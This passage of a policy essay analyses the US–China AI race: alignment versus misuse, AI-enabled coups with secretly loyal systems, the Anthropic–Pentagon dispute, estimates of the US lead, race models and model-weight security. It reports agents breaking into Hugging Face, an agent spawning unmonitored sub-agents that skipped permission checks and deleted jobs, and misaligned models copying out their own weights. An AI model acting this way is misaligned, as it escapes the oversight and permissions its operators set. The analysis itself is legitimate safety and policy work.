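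Some of the people who replied agree. One says that American productivity gains over the past 50 years have mostly enriched the very wealthy, and that China would be more likely to share what AI produces. This is doubtful, and another participant answers that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to stimulate the economy by investing in strategic industries rather than giving ordinary people money to spend. A third says that American talk of a Manhattan Project for AI sounds like a call for global domination.

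That last complaint points to a gap in the case for American control. Elections and constitutional rights mostly protect a country's own people. Amodei himself wants an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own population, but he considers the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries. The Decoder quotes him as wanting democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Someone in Brazil or Indonesia can't vote in American elections and may not be reassured by the Fourth Amendment's protections for people in the United States.

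For someone who is neither American nor Chinese, the difference between the two governments is probably smaller than for an American, but it isn't zero. Americans can and often do publicly oppose what their government does to foreigners. An American in the discussion says that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, while people they talked to in China were usually confused about what other policy a country would have. This is an anecdote about a few conversations, but it suggests that a foreigner would have more allies in Washington than in Beijing.

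### Why better alignment makes the holder matter more

A government's character makes a difference only if the AI obeys the government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, explain the connection. Suppose somebody builds an AI that is powerful enough to dominate humanity. If it is misaligned, it may take over, but nobody can reliably use it to set up a dictatorship. If it is aligned with a group of people, they can use it to rule everybody else. So work on alignment may reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of a human one. (They call the human one "misuse", a term they use broadly enough to include domination.)

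They don't think the tradeoff is inevitable. If developers aligned an AI with everyone whose interests count morally, nobody would be left outside the group for it to harm. An AI might also be aligned well enough not to take over, and still refuse to help its owners take over.

The people who train a system can usually retrain it. If they use human feedback, a government could choose the people who provide it. Bai and colleagues, who developed constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives the feedback, acknowledged in 2022 that it could also make harmful systems easier to train. Safety researchers want a system to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it, so that they can fix its mistakes. But a dictator who got hold of a corrigible system could change it to serve the dictatorship.

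Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Once a powerful enough AI tries to take over, laws and elections can't do much about it. But whether people misuse an obedient AI depends on what they want, who else has access, and who is watching them. This is a reason to expect the risk of domination to differ more between America and China than the risk of loss of control.

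An example with invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose China is better at stopping a runaway system, so its chance of losing control is always 10 percentage points lower than America's. But suppose an American government that kept control would have a 30% chance of using AI to dominate other people, and a Chinese government that kept control would have a 60% chance. A good outcome means that people keep control of AI and nobody uses it to dominate others.

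| How hard alignment is | US loses control | China loses control | Good outcome under US | Good outcome under China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearly impossible | 90% | 80% | 7% | 8% |
| Hard | 50% | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Fairly easy | 15% | 5% | 60% | 38% |

If alignment is nearly impossible, the two governments do about equally badly, with China slightly ahead because it is better at stopping the system. If alignment is fairly easy, America is ahead by more than 20 points. Yudkowsky could therefore think it hardly matters which country wins while Amodei thinks it matters enormously, even if they had the same opinion of both governments.

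These figures leave out the effect of racing. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, a competitive race makes every kind of risk worse, so easing it would help against both takeover and misuse. They think outside risk assessments and legal liability for AI harms would also help against both. People who disagree about the two governments could still agree on those measures.

### A few people in either country

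"America" and "China" are shorthand for the particular people who give an AI its orders. There may be only a few of them, even in a democracy.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in a country like the United States. A coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their refusal matter much less.

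Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into their systems, so that military robots passed every security test and then carried out a coup after the army had deployed them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, gaining power until nobody could stop them.

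The last of these might not look like a coup at first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company's most advanced systems will first run inside the company. It might never sell them, because an AI that can do AI research is worth more to the company as a way of getting further ahead. The company could then become extremely powerful before voters or legislators knew the systems existed.

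Stix and colleagues want companies to restrict who can use such systems, monitor that use and tell selected government agencies what the systems can do. These measures would help against an ambitious company executive, but much less against an ambitious president, who might be in charge of those agencies. Davidson and colleagues prefer to spread access more widely. They also want developers to train AI not to help with coups, outsiders to check it for secret loyalties, and governments to buy from several suppliers.

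Shih says China's ruling party also fears that somebody, possibly one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. But China has less to lose from a coup in one respect, since one man already makes most of the important decisions. America's main advantage is that no one person does, and a successful coup would end that. A single government project to beat China to superintelligence could make a coup more likely, because it would put the best AI in the hands of a few officials.

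### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which continued into 2026, tested who decides how the government may use AI. It began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on an internal platform called GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The department asked instead for a clause permitting "all lawful uses."

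Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon wouldn't accept limits from a private contractor. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* values the contract under negotiation at $200 million. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. The label effectively barred Anthropic from government contracts, and the company sued.

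Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March and ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* (2026), she accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security but saw the label as retaliation for criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal and Anthropic was fighting a second designation, under a different law, in another court.

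The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should be in charge. Voters elect the president and Congress but not Amodei, and a company that can veto military decisions has a great deal of power. If the law allows something the public wouldn't want, the usual remedy is to change the law. Amodei partly agrees. He says that mass surveillance is already illegal in the United States but that AI may create situations existing law didn't foresee, and he has called for new legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

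The US government's response is much harder to defend. It could have bought its AI elsewhere, but it tried to punish Anthropic for saying no. A government that does this to a company over two restrictions might do worse to get control of a superintelligence. But Anthropic could criticize the government in public, sue it and win, while a Chinese company in the same position would have to go to courts that answer to the Communist Party.

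Anthropic's victory doesn't prevent the government from using AI in the ways Anthropic objected to. Judge Lin ruled on the punishment of Anthropic, and the Pentagon can still look for a supplier that will accept "all lawful uses". If it finds one, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons will depend on Congress, the courts and the people who give the orders.

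## Does a lead over rivals make AI development safer?

Aschenbrenner's point that a leader with time in hand can afford to slow down is now the main safety argument for holding China back.

Amodei made his own version of this argument in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination, and would have no good options. A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Amodei preferred to slow China down with export controls, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful.

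By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use some of that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that two things had convinced him companies must slow down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

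His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this is legally difficult without government help.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and work out how to verify them.

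Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when looking for dangerous behavior in models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviors directly.

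But he puts a limit on the second step. In a passage that Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

A bigger lead would allow a longer slowdown. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed loopholes in the chip controls and disrupted distillation. The company expects a close race to push developers into releasing models without proper testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better from a position of strength.

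### How far ahead the United States is

No one can measure a lead directly, so researchers usually estimate how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the best one from the country or group that is behind.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far some models lag behind others, using an index that combines many tests. It has compared Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For the second comparison, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* takes the best open model available on each day, finds the last date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better, and counts the days since then.

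Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses a fixed version of a different index so that changes in the tests don't distort the trend. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on his work, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By December 3, 2026, the gap had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model.

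Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated those with published questions from those with secret ones. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, gives a recent figure for China based on dozens of tests.

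| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Best open model and closed models, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
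| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest the usual estimates of the lead are too low. A developer can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look closer to the frontier than it is. The figures also cover only released models. If American companies keep their best systems to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is bigger.

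Some comparisons report scores without converting them into time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Even a few points can take months to gain, especially near the top of a test. President Trump gave a much larger estimate in September, saying America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. None of the estimates in the table puts the United States a full year ahead today.

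Amodei's plan fits poorly with these numbers. The extra year or two he would like is longer than the entire current lead, and about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028. In his 2025 example, the leader used a quarter of its lead for safety, which would be less than two months of a seven-month lead.

### What safety rules cost

Most of the safety rules governments have considered would take far less time than that. Alexander estimated their cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He looked at bills in California and New York that would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

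He guessed that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train. People at AI labs told him that delays and complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of the cost of training. He allowed another 1% for external audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next.

Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. If safety rules made training 2% more expensive, an American company could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, rather than ten times. At one to two years per factor of ten, that would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

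Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about two to one. By the same conversion, a drop from ten to one to two to one would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. He complains that some people who call safety rules a gift to China also want to sell it these chips. 80,000 Hours gives the example of David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, who said of the American lead that "every month counts" and pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

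Alexander's estimate is rough, but even if the true delay were ten times longer, the rules would set America back by only a month or two. This doesn't show that America's lead is large enough for what Amodei now proposes, because deliberately building the next model more slowly would cause a much longer delay than testing a model and publishing a policy.

### How copying uses up the lead

America's lead would be longer if Chinese companies couldn't copy American models. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, closes roughly half the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude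 in three months, about nine times as many as the three companies it accused of distillation in February combined.

Distillation reduces a lead gradually, but stealing the weights could eliminate much of it in a day. Theft would be most dangerous once AI could do most of the work of AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Country A has such a model and is two steps from superintelligence. At full speed each step takes four months, so A needs eight. Country B is at least 12 months from having a model like A's and has a fifth of A's computing power. A's analysts' best guess is that, once B had such a model, it would need 20 months for each step, or 40 in all. But nobody has done this, and they can't rule out that B would find shortcuts and finish both steps in five months.

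Without a theft, B could have superintelligence in 17 months at the earliest (12 + 5). A can spend nine months on alignment, or on negotiating with B, and still be sure of finishing first. If B steals the weights, it skips the first 12 months and could finish in five months, three months before A could finish at full speed.

B would still probably need 40 months, so A probably has plenty of time. But if A's government believes that B would use a superintelligence to conquer A, it might plan for the possibility that B needs only five months and stop spending time on safety. The theft would then have made A's system more dangerous too, even without altering it.

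### Whether the leader would slow down

A lead over rivals makes AI development safer only if the leader uses some of that time to work on safety. President Trump has said he won't. On the day he claimed a lead of a year or more, he told reporters that America "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He treated the size of the lead as a reason to keep it, and said the people who wanted brakes were trying to stop America's progress.

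When Qian visited Washington in 2026, several people said that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. Nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. Judging by their policies, they seemed to think a larger lead was always better.

Qian thinks this is partly psychological. When tests show China months behind, people point to some other advantage that might soon let it catch up, but most of those advantages look weak on closer examination. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. People also worry about researchers going home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If no amount of evidence makes the lead feel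 safe, people can keep saying "get ahead first" forever.

This is a serious problem for the argument that a lead makes AI development safer. The government could address it by saying in advance how it would use the time. For example, it could say that once America was a year ahead, companies would spend three months of that year on testing and alignment. Amodei has called for slowing down now, without waiting for a bigger lead, but he doesn't give a figure either. Qian quotes him as wanting the lead to be "as large as possible".

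The record so far isn't encouraging. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and at one point China was 14 months behind. During those years the leading American companies weakened or dropped their promises to pause development. Amodei can fairly argue that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, but that argument is getting weaker because he thinks the models are now well worth studying.

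Part of the reason is that a company seven months ahead of every Chinese developer may be only weeks ahead of another American one, and it will lose customers to that competitor if it stops for half a year. Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the American companies, while no law binds both America and China. The second step of his plan is therefore essential, because no American company can use much of the lead over China to pause development until they all slow down together.

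Ryan Greenblatt, who studies ways of keeping misaligned AI under control, has estimated how the risk of an AI takeover might depend on both the time available for safety work and the will to do it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a series of situations, each with less political will than the one before. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, only a small team inside the company is working on safety, with limited computing power. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where there is the least will to act.

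These figures are one researcher's judgment, and they don't show how much a lead by itself improves safety, because the people in charge also care less about safety in each successive plan. A company with a two-year lead but no interest in safety could be in Plan E, while one that cared a great deal but had only a two-month lead would at best be in Plan C. Still, Greenblatt's estimates suggest that America's current seven-month lead would be worth using.

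### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how careful a leader can be without losing its lead. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

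A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then have about an *s* − Δ chance of success, worth *s* − Δ points. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*) points. Overtaking pays whenever the first number is bigger than the second, which happens when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore be this careful and no more:

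*s* = Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. This is Amodei's argument in algebraic form. But halving the enmity to 0.25 would have the same effect as doubling the lead, and a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the chance of disaster at 60%.

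Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the leading team is likely to have a closer rival. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so it falls from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five.

A surprising result of the model is that knowing about teams' capabilities can make a disaster more likely. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams and µ = *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

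If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks with safety because it knows it can win only if its rivals are weak too. If the teams also know one another's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
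|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Development is always safest when teams know no one's strength, not even their own, though letting them know every team's strength can be safer than letting each know only its own. The last row is safer than the second because its µ is higher, so ability counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

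Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can destroy the trust that an agreement needs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that governments should hide their progress from each other. Their model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, but real developers don't know this. A leader that wrongly thought its system was safe would see no reason to use any of its lead to take precautions, however big the lead was.

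### How a rival might respond

The formula treats the lead and the enmity as separate, but trying to get further ahead can make a rival more hostile. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, makes this objection to Amodei in *The Race to What?* (2026). He says an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a sign that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

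Bauschard also asks what kind of lead is meant. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI running in more factories and vehicles. A better model doesn't produce drones by itself, since somebody has to find the minerals and build the drones. This makes a lead of a few months look less decisive in a war, and makes giving up some of it less frightening for America.

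Bauschard also objects that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that China's AI will obey the state that built it. This isn't quite fair, because in a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run the risks of misalignment, and that China could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". But the objection does apply to anyone who treats an American lead as safe in itself.

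In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe: preventive war, loss of control, domination, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, which competition makes hard to refuse. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is not a reason to dismiss the others.

They describe the thinking behind a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The numbers show how good each outcome is, first for Country A and then for Country B, though only their ranking matters.

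| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get a payoff of 2, though each would get 3 if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else. Suppose these problems reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. (The reduced values are invented.) If B holds back, A now does better to hold back, since 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still does better to race, since 1 is more than 0. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

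They accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race. But they doubt that China is certain to race, and they argue that America can influence China's decision through cooperation and perhaps careful deterrence. The weak point in this argument is that a country may not be able to tell what its rival is doing until it is too late. America would get the payoff of 0 if it wrongly believed that China was holding back.

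By their definition, a racing country tries to avoid slowing itself down and tries to slow its rivals. Amodei rejects the first aim and accepts the second. His position does differ from Trump's policy, but the difference may be hard for the Chinese government to see, because the export controls look the same however the US government uses the time gained.

### The talks between America and China

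When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

Neither government agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterward, he said he didn't want to open America's AI to China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either country should be able to send a quick warning about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,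 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Even so, a working channel between the two governments could be useful. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might keep the Chinese government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither country would have to give up any advantage or trust the other very much.

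A slowdown would require much more trust, because each side would need to know that the other wasn't secretly continuing development. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that treaties might make things 10% safer, which would be well worth having. He thought the two governments would do more only if they saw convincing evidence that AI was about to endanger human civilization. The break-in at Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but two months after it, Trump was still promising not to slow AI development.

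## How well can model weights be protected from theft?

A seven-month lead isn't worth much if a rival can copy the leader's best model in a day. The argument that models are worth protecting whoever holds them also assumes that companies can protect them. Companies can probably keep out most criminals at the moment, but not a major intelligence service determined to steal the weights.

### Five levels of security

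People who work on this problem mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024). RAND based the scale on past attacks and interviews with about 30 experts. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as using software flaws or stolen passwords, but others involve bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, or breaking into the building. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five kinds of attackers, and RAND then worked out what a company would need to stop each kind.

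| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | Standard security products and cloud services |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice everywhere, with weights kept only on guarded servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defense |
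| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Critical protections in hardware; four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A network cut off from the outside world, except for serving customers; eight layers |

The same agency can be an SL4 or an SL5 threat, depending on how much it wants the weights. In a routine operation (SL4), the company is one of a hundred or more targets that year. A top-priority operation (SL5) might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

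RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever do much to hinder a top-priority operation. The upper part of the scale is therefore informed guesswork, though there seems to be no better scale available.

RAND also mostly assumed that the spies were foreign. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to break in or use the law against it.

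### Where the companies stand

AI companies don't usually announce their level on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to guess. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, put most of them between SL2 and SL3 in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025) similarly estimated in *Security* that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

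Anthropic has been the most specific about its own security. In its February 2026 risk report, it said it had designed its protections to stop most attackers who don't work for governments. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and lets only approved software run on staff computers. It doesn't claim to stop governments that target it specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

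Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but ASL-3 is not meant to stop the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic was blunter in its next risk report, in August. It said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It expects the problem to get harder because companies are adding data centers run by providers with uneven security, and models are improving faster than the defenses around them. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as companies clamp down on distillation and false accounts.

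Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic's candor but not its security. He thinks it would be extremely bad if someone stole the unreleased model that the report revealed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he notes that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. He argues that Anthropic should be trying very hard to meet that standard itself.

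In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It thinks AI could be automating the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, the model most worth stealing could exist before those improvements are finished. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of its more experimental security research by four and a half months so that staff could work on basic security.

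OpenAI has said less about which attackers it can stop. In 2025 it described hardware protections, cryptography and defenses against insiders in general terms. In August 2026 it rated its Astra model "Critical" for risk and promised more protection against theft, especially better encryption of the weights, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI also described new monitoring for data theft by its own models, meant to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

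Two recent incidents suggest that even ordinary precautions can fail. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They got no weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could skip permission checks and that nobody was monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake.

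### What a newer standard would add

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart helps lead, is trying to work out how a company could reach RAND's top security level. It thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing. In March it published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

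In the draft, a company would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in even more isolated areas, each inside a single building, where only approved code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending out the weights even if every other defense failed. People would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. Staff would go through five levels of vetting, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone.

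Thiergart and colleagues also consider theft by the model itself, since a misaligned AI might try to copy itself out. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this plausible. Many of the defenses against spies would also help here, but the draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, though they may choose not to. The draft leaves large questions open. Companies now train models across several sites, which may be impossible if the data has to travel on disks. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without the government's help. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an enemy has doctored.

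A model that serves the public can't be on a sealed network, so it needs a different design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a building for running finished models, with one-way data links and separate compartments for different parts of the system. The building would meet SL5, but its connections would be limited and operators couldn't freely change its software. A bank or a defense ministry might accept those limits more easily than a company that updates its chatbot every week.

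### The record of theft

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to press coverage of letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent to five AI companies in September 2026. RAND counted one clear case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The leaked models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The best-known conviction is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took trade secrets. Thiergart described a Google engineer leaving with more than 500 documents about chip design, a serious theft but not one of weights.

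This short list is weak evidence of how much spies steal. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and an intelligence agency has every reason to use the copy quietly. A company that notices the theft may prefer not to tell anyone. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that American agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Ladish says that most of the targets in leaked NSA records don't appear in any public disclosure.

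Suppose the public learns of one in ten thefts by states. If spies had stolen three frontier models, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that the public had heard of none of the thefts. Someone who initially thought three thefts and no thefts were equally likely should, after hearing of none, still put the chance of three at about 42%.

The lack of reported thefts is better evidence about criminals than about other potential thieves. Criminals would want to rent out or publish a stolen model, and somebody would eventually recognize it. But the lack of reports may also mean that few people have needed to steal weights, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones and distillation is cheap. That could change if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

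### The case for giving up

Past breaches support pessimism about security. China stole plans for the F-35 fighter through some of the less secure companies that worked on it. It also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, many of them from applications for security clearances. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, though Iran had gone to great lengths to protect it. A reader of Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) added that even the CIA and the NSA haven't kept out every mole.

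Model weights look harder to protect than most secrets because the company that holds them has to keep using them. They run on thousands of chips, with constantly changing software from many suppliers. Some pessimists think that security good enough to stop a top intelligence agency would more or less shut the company down, and a competitor without such security would take the lead.

SL5 could be expensive and hard to put in place. Ladish guessed that it might take a third of an AI company's budget, and he cited RAND's view that the necessary research could take five years. Thiergart said that American security clearances were too slow for the industry and that many of its best engineers weren't citizens. Keeping researchers from knowing about one another's work, as secret government projects do, would slow them down too much, and few of them want to move to a data center in the desert.

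### Brundage's reply

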